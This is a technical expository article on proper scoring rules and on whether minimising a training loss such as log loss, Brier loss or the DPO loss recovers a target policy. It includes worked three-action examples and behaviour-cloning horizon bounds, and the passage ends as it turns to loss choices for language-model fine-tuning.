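# Proper scoring rules and whether minimising a training loss recovers the true policy

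## What makes a loss proper, and what else recovery requires

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster cannot improve her expected grade by reporting probabilities other than the ones she believes. Meteorologists developed the idea around 1950 to judge rain forecasts, and statisticians later turned it into a general method for estimating probabilities from data. In machine learning, scoring rules are usually called loss functions, with the sign chosen so that lower is better. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers and language models, is one of the oldest scoring rules.

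The same mathematics applies to systems that learn how to act. A policy is a rule π(y|x) that gives the probability of each action y in a situation x; for a language model, x is a prompt and y a response. Developers usually want training to produce a particular policy, called the target policy. It may be the behaviour of an expert, which they try to copy from recorded demonstrations, or the best policy under some objective, which they try to reach by asking people which of two responses is better. Either way, they choose a loss and train the system to minimise it. Whether the policy that minimises the loss is the target policy depends partly on whether the loss is proper, and partly on several other conditions that are easier to overlook.

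### Three actions and four losses

Suppose that an expert, in one fixed situation, picks among three actions with probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A learner watches her and reports probabilities q = (q₁, q₂, q₃) of its own. A loss ℓ(q, y) attaches a number to the report q when the expert takes action y. A single action carries little information, so the quantity of interest is the average over her actions:

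L(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) ℓ(q, y)

Statisticians call this number the population loss because the average training loss would equal it with unlimited data. When there are many situations, the population loss also averages over them. A minimiser is a report that gives the lowest population loss. There may be one minimiser, many, or none.

The table gives the expected loss of three reports under four candidate losses. The reports are the true probabilities, an overconfident version of them, and a report that is certain of action 1. Log loss is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the report gave to the action the expert took and the logarithm is natural. Brier loss is the squared distance between the report and the outcome coded as 0s and a 1, so that action 2 becomes (0, 1, 0). Linear loss is 1 − q(y). Zero-one loss is 0 if the expert takes the action the report ranks highest, and 1 otherwise.

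| Report q | Log | Brier | Linear | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.898 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | 1.003 | 0.605 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The top left entry, for instance, is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303. One entry is infinite because the expert takes action 2 or 3 four times in ten, and the certain report gives both probability zero.

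A loss is proper if L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q) for every pair of distributions p and q. It is strictly proper if, in addition, the two sides are equal only when q = p. Requiring the inequality for every p rules out a loss that ignores the outcome and only measures how far the report is from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Such a loss would be lowest at the right report for this expert, but useless for any other. To distinguish this weaker property, *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a loss "p-proper" if it satisfies the inequality for one particular p.

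Linear loss is not proper, since the honest report has the highest expected loss of the three. The expected loss is 1 − Σ p(y)q(y), which is linear in q, and a linear function over a triangle takes its lowest value at a corner. The minimiser therefore puts all its probability on the expert's favourite action and ignores the rest of her behaviour. The loss is still intuitively appealing, and it has been used in language-model training. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a friend who believes the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%. If she earns whatever probability she gave to the actual weather, she expects 0.54 by reporting her true beliefs and 0.7 by saying that sun is certain.

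Zero-one loss behaves differently. It is 0.4 for all three reports and would be 0.4 for (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) as well, because only the top-ranked action counts. Nothing scores lower than the truth, so the loss is proper, but a great many reports score the same as the truth, so it is not strictly proper. A learner that minimises it finds out what the expert does most often and nothing about how often. An even emptier case appears in the lecture notes of Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*: a constant loss, which ignores the report altogether, is proper too. Plain properness, then, guarantees very little. (Some authors, Neyman among them, write "proper" where most of the literature writes "strictly proper", so theorems need reading with care.)

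### From paying weathermen to fitting models

Under the grading systems used in 1950, a weather forecaster could often improve his marks by "hedging", or forecasting something other than what he expected. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed the squared-distance score as a remedy in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He tried it on ten forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong every time). Rain fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster without any skill, who gives the same probability every time, always scores best by giving the observed frequency. Here that is 0.3, which scores 0.42, while 0.2 scores 0.44.

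That last remark already anticipates the use of scoring rules in training, though Brier was concerned with incentives. Border reports that the literature generally credits Brier with showing that strictly proper rules exist, but he finds the argument hard to follow. I. J. Good showed soon afterwards that the logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. In 1956 John McCarthy stated, without a full proof, which rules qualify in general. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) later described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he tells you his actual subjective probabilities. Leonard Savage made such rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became a standard journal article in 2007, treated the general result rigorously.

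Gneiting and Raftery also describe a second use of strictly proper scores, which is fitting models to data. The method is to average the score over a sample for each model in a family and choose the model with the best average. As the sample grows, the choice should approach the true model. Maximum likelihood, which fits a model by making the observed data as probable as possible, is this method with log loss. The distribution that generated the data takes the place of the forecaster's belief, so the inequality that made honesty the best strategy now makes the true distribution the minimiser of the expected loss. In their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) describe properness as the population counterpart of consistency, the requirement that an estimate should converge on the truth.

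### Every proper loss comes from a convex function

The table shows that log loss and Brier loss pass the test for properness on three reports. We need a theorem to prove that they pass on every report and to identify which other losses do. The theorem applies to losses that are finite, except that they may be infinite when an action occurs that the report gave probability zero.

Such a loss is proper if and only if there is a convex function G on the set of probability distributions with

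ℓ(q, y) = −G(q) − ⟨g(q), e_y − q⟩

Here e_y is the distribution that puts probability 1 on action y, and the angle brackets denote the sum of products of matching entries. The term g(q) is a subgradient of G at q, which is the slope of a plane that touches the graph of G at q and never rises above it. The loss is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex, meaning its graph contains no straight segments.

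Neyman explains this geometrically. With three actions, the possible distributions form a triangle, each corner of which makes one action certain, and G is a bowl above the triangle. The loss for a report q comes from a plane that touches the underside of the bowl at q. If action y occurs, the loss is the negative of the plane's height over corner y. The average of the corner heights, weighted by p, is the plane's height over p, so the expected loss is the negative of that height. An honest report uses the plane that touches the bowl at p. Any other report uses a plane that either passes below the bowl at p or meets it there, so its expected loss is at least as high.

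The proof follows the picture. Start with a loss of the stated form. Averaging over y gives L(p, q) = −G(q) − ⟨g(q), p − q⟩, and an honest report has L(p, p) = −G(p). Subtract:

L(p, q) − L(p, p) = G(p) − G(q) − ⟨g(q), p − q⟩

The right-hand side is the gap at p between the bowl and the plane that touches it at q. The plane never rises above the bowl, so the gap is never negative and the loss is proper. If the gap were zero for some q other than p, the plane would meet the bowl at both points and contain the chord joining them. Between those points the bowl can't go below the plane or above the chord, so it would have to be straight from q to p, which strict convexity rules out.

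Conversely, if L is a proper loss and G(p) = −L(p, p), then G(p) is the maximum of −L(p, q) over all reports q. For each fixed q, −L(p, q) is linear in p, so G is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Properness also gives G(p) ≥ −L(p, q) = G(q) + ⟨−ℓ(q, ·), p − q⟩ for all p and q, which is the condition for −ℓ(q, ·) to be a subgradient of G at q. Substituting this subgradient into the formula recovers the original loss.

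The last step is to show that strict properness makes G strictly convex. Take two different distributions p and p′ and a mixture m strictly between them. Then G(m) = −L(m, m) is the same mixture of −L(p, m) and −L(p′, m). By strict properness, these are smaller than G(p) and G(p′) respectively, so G(m) is strictly less than the same mixture of G(p) and G(p′). Border calls the proof surprisingly easy; Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, handle infinite values more carefully.

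Log loss comes from G(p) = Σ p(y) log p(y), and Brier loss from G(p) = Σ p(y)² − 1. Both functions are strictly convex, so both losses are strictly proper for any number of actions. Zero-one loss comes from G(p) = max p(y) − 1, which is convex but not strictly, because it is made of linear pieces, one for each action that can be the most probable. The three reports in the table all lie on the piece for action 1, so the zero-one column shows 0.4 for each of them.

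The linear loss and the Brier loss both give the honest report 0.54, because under either loss an honest report has expected value 1 − Σ p(y)². Both therefore produce the same bowl, which is smooth and so has only one tangent plane at each point. The Brier loss gives that tangent plane. The linear loss gives a plane through the same point with half the slope, which cuts into the bowl and so allows a dishonest report to do better. Written out, the Brier loss is 1 − 2q(y) + Σ_j q_j². Removing the sum of squares leaves the linear loss, up to a scale factor and a constant. That sum penalises concentrating probability, and it is 0.46 for the honest report and 1 for the report that is certain of action 1.

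### Excess loss as a distance

The gap between the bowl and the plane is called the Bregman divergence from p to q with respect to G. For a proper loss it equals the excess loss, which is the expected loss of a report minus the lowest achievable expected loss. The lowest achievable loss is seldom zero, because an expert who randomises is unpredictable even to someone who knows her probabilities. The 0.898 in the table is the entropy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and comes entirely from this unpredictability, so only the excess loss measures error.

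For log loss, the logarithms combine and the excess becomes

Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p. For the report (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) this is 0.6 log 0.75 + 0.4 log 2 = 0.105, matching the difference between 1.003 and 0.898 in the table. For Brier loss the excess is the squared distance Σ (p(y) − q(y))². The same report gives 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.065, again the difference in the table, and the certain report gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26, the difference between 0.80 and 0.54. (Bao and Takatsu define the Brier loss with a factor of one half, so their figures would be half as large.)

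Any two strictly proper losses have zero excess expected loss only at the true distribution, but they can penalise other reports differently. If a report gives probability zero to an action the expert sometimes takes, its expected log loss is infinite, while its expected Brier loss is finite. This difference doesn't change where the population minimum lies, as long as the learner can represent the true policy.

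### Five conditions for recovering a policy

Everything so far concerns a learner that sees the expert's actions, in one situation, and may report any distribution it likes. Training a policy rarely offers that much. For the minimiser to be the target policy, and for a nearly minimal policy to be nearly the target, five conditions are enough:

- The loss is strictly proper for whatever the learner actually observes.
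- The distribution of those observations identifies the policy, so that no other policy would produce the same data.
- The data cover the situations, actions or comparisons that matter.
- The model class, meaning the set of policies the learner can represent, contains the target.
- A small excess loss implies a small distance from the target.

The qualification about what the learner observes matters most when training on preferences, where the data record that one response beat another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains a policy directly on such comparisons, applies log loss to the outcome. Zhou and colleagues point out that this loss is strictly proper, which is true for the probability that one response beats the other. With unlimited data, the minimiser will have correct win probabilities for the pairs people compared, but strict properness does not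 establish whether it is also the right policy.

Recovery also requires identification, meaning that no other policy would produce the same distribution of observations. Suppose the learner sees only whether the expert took action 1. Log loss on that event is strictly proper, and training will recover its probability, 0.6. But the expert's policy, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), produces the same distribution of observations as (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4, 0), so more data would not separate them. Or suppose the learner sees only comparisons between actions 1 and 2, action 1 wins two-thirds of them, and the learner models the chance that action 1 wins as q₁/(q₁ + q₂). Every policy that makes action 1 twice as likely as action 2 then fits perfectly, including (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which takes action 3 four times as often as the expert does.

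In that second case, comparisons involving action 3 would settle the matter, so it could equally be called a failure of coverage. The distinction still matters in practice, because collecting data from the missing places fixes a coverage problem but not a blind spot in the form of the data. For coverage of situations, Waghmare and Ziegel prove that a loss is strictly proper exactly when, for every joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, minimising its average recovers the distribution of outcomes given the input, for almost every input *drawn from the data distribution*. So only a strictly proper loss can do this in general, and even then the guarantee is limited to inputs from that distribution. If the expert never met situation B while anyone was recording, the learner's policy in B does not enter the population loss, and any behaviour there does equally well. If B makes up one situation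 in a thousand, using the overconfident report from the table only in B adds about 0.0001 to the log loss, which is too little to have much effect on training.

When the model class does not contain the target, statisticians call the problem misspecified, and the choice among strictly proper losses starts to affect which policy is learned. Suppose a learner can represent only two policies, (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.6, 0.39, 0.01). Their excess log losses are 0.105 and 0.152, so log loss selects the first, which overstates the probability of the most likely action. Their excess Brier losses are 0.065 and 0.016, so Brier loss selects the second, which almost never takes action 3. Each loss selects the policy closest to the target by its own measure of distance, so neither choice is a mistake. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements persist even with infinite data, and think the loss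 has to be chosen with the application in mind.

No training run reaches the exact minimum, so a guarantee about the minimiser is of little use unless near-minimisers are also near the target. Bao and Takatsu prove that, for a finite set of actions, strict properness is both necessary and sufficient for the report to approach the truth as the excess loss goes to zero. The speed depends on how sharply the loss's convex function curves. A loss is strongly proper if its excess is at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between the report and the truth. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (2019) extends the convex-function theorem to show that a proper loss is strongly proper exactly when its convex function is strongly convex, meaning curved by at least some fixed amount everywhere.

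Log loss qualifies, so the distance between report and truth is at most √(2 × excess loss). For the overconfident report, the bound is 0.46 and the actual distance is 0.25. Bao and Takatsu also show that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, no guarantee can shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss, so guaranteeing ten times the accuracy requires cutting the excess loss to a hundredth.

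These bounds, however, concern the distribution of what the learner observes. If the policy is a further function of that distribution, the function can magnify errors. For example, when the starting model considers two responses equally likely, DPO models the odds that the first wins as the policy's odds of choosing it, raised to a power β. Suppose β is 0.1 and people prefer the first response 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The target policy then has odds of 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, and chooses the first response 98% of the time. A policy that has not changed from the starting model predicts a win rate of 50%. Its excess log loss is only 0.020, even though it chooses the first response 50% of the time instead of 98%.

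Strict properness concerns the population loss, and minimising the loss on a finite sample can give a different answer. Five demonstrations from the expert will contain no instance of action 3 about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). When that happens, a learner free to report any distribution minimises its log loss on the sample by giving action 3 probability zero, which makes its population loss infinite. Recovering the expert's policy from a sample therefore also depends on having more data or restricting the model.

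### How to check the conditions

Three methods do most of the work, and they are good at different things.

One is to write the excess loss as a divergence. Subtract the expected loss at the truth from the expected loss at an arbitrary report and simplify. If the result is the Bregman divergence of a strictly convex function, the loss is strictly proper and the proof is finished. If it can go negative, the loss is improper. For linear loss the subtraction gives Σ p(y)(p(y) − q(y)), which is −0.07 for the overconfident report, and one such number is enough. With many situations, and an expert policy π* as the target, the same calculation gives

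excess loss = Σ_x d(x) D(π*(·|x), π(·|x))

where d(x) is the frequency of situation x in the data and D is the divergence. This formula displays coverage along with properness: a situation with d(x) = 0 has dropped out of the sum. When the data are comparisons, the divergence has win probabilities inside it and not action probabilities, so someone still has to show that equal win probabilities imply equal policies.

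The quickest way to find out that minimising a loss does not recover the true policy is to look for flat directions, which are small changes to the target policy that keep its probabilities summing to 1 and leave the loss unchanged. Under log loss on the expert's actions, the second derivative of the loss along a change v is Σ v(y)²/p(y). Moving probability from action 3 to action 2 gives 1/0.3 + 1/0.1, about 13, so the loss curves upwards steeply. If the learner sees only whether the expert took action 1, the same change has no effect on the loss.

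A second derivative of zero does not prove that the loss is flat, since t⁴ also has one at its minimum, so it is safer to evaluate the loss itself along the line. Upward curvature everywhere around the target shows only that no other minimiser lies close by; ruling out distant ones takes convexity or some other global argument. Flatness in a network's parameters is harmless if the policy stays the same. For example, most policies compute probabilities by exponentiating a list of scores and dividing by the total, so adding 5 to every score does not change the probabilities.

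The remaining method is to choose a target policy by hand and fit a small table to it, with one adjustable score for each action in each situation. The expected loss is computed exactly, to avoid sampling noise, and gradient descent (repeated small steps downhill) is run from several starting points. With log loss on the expert's actions, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is q(y) − p(y), so the descent can stop only at the target. With linear loss and equal starting probabilities, the score of action 1 rises, the other two fall, and the policy keeps moving towards (1, 0, 0).

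Testing for recovery requires several starting points, as the comparisons between actions 1 and 2 show. Descent on the log loss from equal probabilities ends at (0.453, 0.227, 0.320), which has the correct two-to-one ratio between actions 1 and 2 but is otherwise wrong. Descent from (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) ends at (0.603, 0.302, 0.095). Anyone who tried only the second start would conclude that the method works, even though the probability of action 3 came from the starting point and not from the data.

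A table can refute a claim of recovery but cannot prove one for every target. It also assumes realisability, because one free score per action is enough to represent any policy. Tying scores together tests that assumption. If actions 2 and 3 must share a score, the minimum of the log loss moves to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), leaving an excess loss of 0.052 that further training or data cannot remove.

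## Copying an expert with log loss

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from an expert. Someone records what the expert does in each situation, and the learner trains on the recordings as labelled data, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the label. Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a road vehicle this way in 1988. Language-model pretraining has the same form. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the expert is whoever wrote the text.

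Most such tasks take many steps, and each action affects which situation comes next. At step h, the situation is the state x_h and the action is a_h. A full run, x₁, a₁, …, x_H, a_H, is a trajectory, and its length H is the horizon. The target policy is the expert's policy π*, which may be random. A policy π has log loss −log π(a_h|x_h) at each step, and behaviour cloning with log loss minimises the sum of these losses over all recorded steps.

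### States with data and states without

With unlimited recordings, the excess loss of π has the form given in the previous section, now summed over steps as well:

Σ_h Σ_x d_h(x) KL(π*(·|x), π(·|x))

where d_h(x) is the probability that the expert is in state x at step h, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model class contains π*, the minimiser therefore reproduces even a random expert's whole distribution of actions in every state she visits. States she never visits drop out of the sum. A driver who always keeps to the lane leaves no recordings of how to get a car off the verge.

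Real datasets are finite, so some states that the expert does visit will be missing too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analysed the case where the policy is a table with separate entries for every state and step. In that case, minimising log loss copies the frequencies in the data. If the expert visits a state ten times in the recordings and takes action 1 six times, action 2 three times and action 3 once, the learner's probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The entries for a state that never appears in the recordings are arbitrary.

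We can bound how often this matters. If the expert occupies a state with probability d at some step, that state is absent from all N recordings of the step with probability (1 − d)^N. The state therefore adds d(1 − d)^N, which is at most 0.37/N, to the probability that the expert is in an unrecorded state at that step. With 100 states and 1,000 trajectories, that probability is at most 3.7% at any given step.

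### Why the horizon seemed to count twice

That 3.7% applies to the states the expert visits, but the learner has to act in the states its own actions lead to. One mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, where its training data doesn't show what to do, and it may then make more mistakes. This is called compounding error, and it is the standard objection to behaviour cloning.

Rajaraman and colleagues work out the worst case. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. Over a horizon of H steps, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps. With ε = 0.001, the learner loses about 4.9 steps out of 100 on average, but 18.8 out of 200. Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss because it doubles both the number of steps at which the learner can err and the number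 of steps an error can spoil.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the formal version of this argument. Assume that the expert is deterministic and that training minimises the indicator loss, which is the fraction of recorded steps where the learner picks a different action. Performance is measured by a reward that the learner never sees. J(π) is the expected total reward of π, and R is the most that a trajectory can earn. The learned policy π̂ then satisfies

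J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ R H · log(|Π|/δ)/n

n is the number of trajectories, |Π| is the number of policies in the model class, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and ≲ omits a constant factor. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = H and the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

The derivation has two parts. Standard learning theory bounds the fraction of mistakes by about log(|Π|/δ)/n, and converting mistakes into lost reward multiplies the bound by RH. Foster and colleagues point out that neither part can be improved in general. Longer trajectories need not reduce the fraction of mistakes, because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another and a long trajectory may contain no more information than a short one.

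### Treating a trajectory as one outcome

They avoid this by considering whole trajectories instead of counting mistakes step by step. Under a policy π, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the action probabilities π(a_h|x_h) and the environment's probabilities of producing each state. The environment's factors are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy makes the recordings most probable. Minimising the summed log loss is therefore maximum likelihood for whole trajectories, and the excess loss above is the KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories.

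KL divergence is an awkward measure of success here, because a single zero makes it infinite. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance instead:

D²(P, Q) = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))² = 2 − 2 Σ_τ √(P(τ)Q(τ))

The sum runs over trajectories τ. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose six demonstrations in a single situation show action 1 four times, action 2 twice and action 3 never. The learner assigns the actions probabilities (0.67, 0.33, 0), while the expert's true probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The KL divergence of the learner's distribution from the expert's is infinite, but D² is only 0.10.

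If the model class contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy satisfies

D²(P^π̂, P^π*) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

where P^π is the distribution of trajectories under π. The proof is short. Training can select a wrong policy only if that policy makes the recordings at least as probable as the expert's policy does. Write P for the expert's distribution of trajectories and Q for the wrong policy's. For one recorded trajectory, the average of √(Q(τ)/P(τ)) is at most Σ √(PQ), which is 1 − D²/2. For n independent trajectories, the average of the product is at most (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, and so at most e^(−nD²/2). A non-negative quantity can reach 1 with probability no greater than its average, so this also bounds the chance that the wrong policy wins. Adding up the chances for all the policies that are too far away, and requiring the total to be at most δ, gives the result.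 The horizon never enters, since a trajectory counts as one observation however long it is.

### From distance to lost reward

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R · D². The proof uses ρ, the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a trajectory.

If they never disagree, the learner earns what the expert earns, so the lost reward is at most Rρ. In turn, ρ is at most 4D². One of these bounds concerns disagreements along the expert's trajectories and the other concerns disagreements along the learner's, but ρ is the same in both. The learner and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree doesn't depend on which of them is in control. This lets the proof move from the expert's states to the learner's without adding a factor of H.

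Putting the pieces together gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

With 1,000 policies, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the learner loses at most 8.5% of R, whether a trajectory has 50 steps or 5,000.

Log loss thus answers the compounding objection only by reducing the number of mistakes. A mistake can still ruin the rest of the trajectory, and the bound allows for a loss of R each time. But log loss controls the chance of any mistake in a whole trajectory, so for a fixed model class and dataset, the tolerable rate of mistakes per step falls as trajectories get longer.

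Indicator loss achieves the same rate as log loss if every policy in the class is deterministic, the class contains the expert, and training reaches the exact minimum. If training stops short, an indicator-loss learner that errs on an extra fraction ε of steps can lose RHε, while a log-loss learner whose loss per trajectory is within ε of the minimum loses only about Rε more. This comparison slightly favours log loss because its ε is a sum over all H steps. However, indicator loss cannot recover the action frequencies of a random expert.

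### Rates, and the role of shared parameters

The horizon H can still matter through |Π|, the size of the policy class. A policy has shared parameters if it uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does when generating text. In that case, |Π| need not grow with H. If each step has its own policy, log |Π| grows in proportion to H. In the table below, Π_h is the set of policies available at step h. Rewards are sparse if R stays fixed as H grows, and dense if each step can earn up to 1. The table omits constants and logarithms of n.

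| Expert and model class | Sparse rewards | Dense rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, shared parameters | R log\|Π\| / n | H log\|Π\| / n |
| Deterministic, separate policy for each step | HR log(max\|Π_h\|) / n | H² log(max\|Π_h\|) / n |
| Random, shared parameters | R √(log\|Π\| / n) | H √(log\|Π\| / n) |

This explains an apparent conflict with the tabular analysis. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that with |S| states, every algorithm loses reward of order |S|H²/N in the worst case. Their tables have separate entries for each step, so their result belongs in the second row, where Foster and colleagues also find H². Knowing how the environment responds to actions reduces H² to H^(3/2) for a deterministic expert.

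For experts that randomise, the Hellinger bound is unchanged but gives a weaker guarantee on reward. Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns nothing, and the expert picks the good one 50% of the time and the learner 40%. The learner loses 0.1, although the squared Hellinger distance D² is only about 0.01. For small errors, lost reward is proportional to D, not D², so cutting the loss in reward to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many trajectories. More data is needed because telling 50% from 40% takes many observations, whereas a single disagreement with a deterministic expert is enough to reject a candidate policy.

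The exact result replaces R² with a variance σ², which measures how much the expert's expected reward depends on the actions she happens to draw. Its main term is √(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n). The variance is never more than R², and it is zero for a deterministic expert, which restores the faster rate. With dense rewards it can be as large as H², in which case a learner needs on the order of H² trajectories to learn anything useful, even when choosing between only two policies. If no single action changes the expected reward by more than a fixed amount, σ² is at most proportional to H, and the required number of trajectories is also proportional to H.

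### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction that the horizon doesn't matter. In each experiment they recorded a neural-network expert, gave the learner the same architecture with fresh random weights, and trained it with log loss. They chose the same architecture to try to ensure that the learner could represent the expert. They rescaled rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 on average at every horizon.

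In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk using six continuous joint controls. In the Atari game Beamrider, the learner sees the screen and chooses among nine actions. The experts in both had learned by reinforcement learning, and in the recordings they always took their average or most probable action. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500, the reward lost stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. The researchers suspect this is because longer trajectories contain more examples, since n trajectories of length H supply nH state-action pairs.

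In the language task, the lost reward did increase with H. The learner had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, earning 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Both expert and learner were small, six-layer versions of GPT-2, and the expert had trained on strings that needed exactly H more symbols. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the task itself getting harder, so that representing the expert takes a larger class of policies. In support, they report that a measure of the size of the expert's weights grew with H, and that it grew much less in a driving game where performance also fell only slightly. This fits the theory, but the size of the weights is an indirect measure of complexity, and no experiment held complexity fixed while lengthening the strings.

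In Walker2d, policies trained with squared error did about as well as those trained with log loss. The estimated Hellinger distance predicted reward well under both losses, but validation loss did so only under log loss. Some policies trained with squared error had nearly the same validation loss but earned quite different rewards.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert, or can ask her

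The reply to the compounding objection depends heavily on realisability. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens without it. They construct cases where the best available policy is at squared Hellinger distance ε² from the expert, but log loss selects a policy at squared distance of order ε²H, capped at a constant. The error compounds again in these cases, and more data does not fix it. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step incurs a factor of order H in the worst case. Other estimators avoid this factor in principle, but the one analysed in the paper requires too much computation to use in practice.

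A popular remedy for compounding error is to let the learner act and have the expert label the states it reaches. DAgger is the best-known algorithm of this kind. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster and colleagues prove that when the learner can represent the expert, asking for these labels does not in general improve the dependence on the horizon. With dense rewards, even a learner that can ask must lose on the order of H/n in some tasks with just two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Asking can still help in particular cases, for instance when each step has its own policy. Their analysis also measures data in whole trajectories. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts each labelled state, and proves that asking can then beat cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavior Cloning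 is Not All You Need* that asking also becomes more valuable when the expert's recorded actions are noisy.

### Continuous actions

All these guarantees require the learner's distribution of trajectories to approach the expert's in Hellinger distance. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this is generally impossible when actions are real numbers and the expert is deterministic. If the expert turns a steering wheel by 2 degrees and the learner turns it by 2.001, their distributions have no outcome in common, so the Hellinger distance between them is as large as it can be.

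The paper makes this precise for an expert whose action is a function of one number between 0 and 1, with slope at most 1. From n noiseless examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right action on average. In the worst case, though, its chance of matching the action exactly is zero, however large n is.

People who clone continuous behaviour therefore often use squared error, which penalises a near miss only slightly. Near misses can still do harm when the learner runs. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of control problems where the expert is smooth and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert is in control. A learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to some small ε_n, but when it runs for H steps, its error in at least one of the problems is at least a constant times 1.05^H · ε_n, up to a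 ceiling. At 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,000. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from recordings and returns a smooth policy, with or without random noise of a fixed kind.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the expert's recordings. The state has two coordinates, and near the resting point the expert never deviates in the first. If the learner deviates, it responds with some multiple a of the deviation. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a in system A and by −0.875 + a in system B. Each system's expert would cancel the deviation in one step, with a = −1.5 in A and a = 0.875 in B. To shrink the deviation, the learner needs a between −2.5 and −0.5 in A, but between −0.125 and 1.875 in B. These ranges don't overlap, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in.

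Doing nothing would be safe in either system. In A, it would be safe because the second coordinate counteracts the first. But copying the expert's recorded behaviour cancels that effect and makes the system unstable. The initial deviation comes from another region of the state space, where the expert follows a complicated function that the learner can only approximate.

The last of the five conditions in the previous section fails here, because a small excess loss no longer implies a small distance between the trajectories that the two policies produce. The learner can represent the expert, so realisability holds, and a learner with zero squared error would still take the expert's exact action in almost every state the expert visits. The failure is possible because of a gap in coverage. The recordings do not show how the expert would respond to a deviation in the first coordinate, and the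 learner's small errors produce such deviations.

In simulations of the construction with 32 steps, the cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even though its validation loss fell. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies. The construction is a worst case, and Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, showed no such decline. But the good result in Walker2d is weak evidence for the theorem, because the Hellinger bound also does not strictly cover a recorded expert that always plays one exact action.

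Better coverage can remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread out smoothly enough, and the expert corrects disturbances, the error of squared-error cloning grows only polynomially. Changing the form of the policy can help too. In their simulations, the error did not grow exponentially when the learner committed to several actions at a time, a technique called action chunking. Making fewer decisions cannot be the whole reason this works, because in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), policies that chose an action at every step but based it on an earlier state performed about as well.

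Another option is to divide the actions into a finite number of bins, which makes a small Hellinger distance attainable again. The learner then copies the expert's choice of bin and executes a representative action from that bin, which differs slightly from the expert's action. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the resulting error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the binned policy's probabilities change gradually from state to state. A deterministic expert can violate the second condition, because a tiny change in the state may move her action from one bin to the next. The error from binning depends on the width of the bins, so more demonstrations do not reduce it.

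## Replacing log loss when training language models on demonstrations

A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so the trajectory-level guarantees for log loss, which fail with continuous actions, still hold. Researchers have still looked for a better loss, mostly for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of demonstrations. Some have tried other strictly proper losses, which keep the expert's distribution as the only minimiser. Others train the model to maximise the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its logarithm, which moves the minimum away from the expert's distribution.

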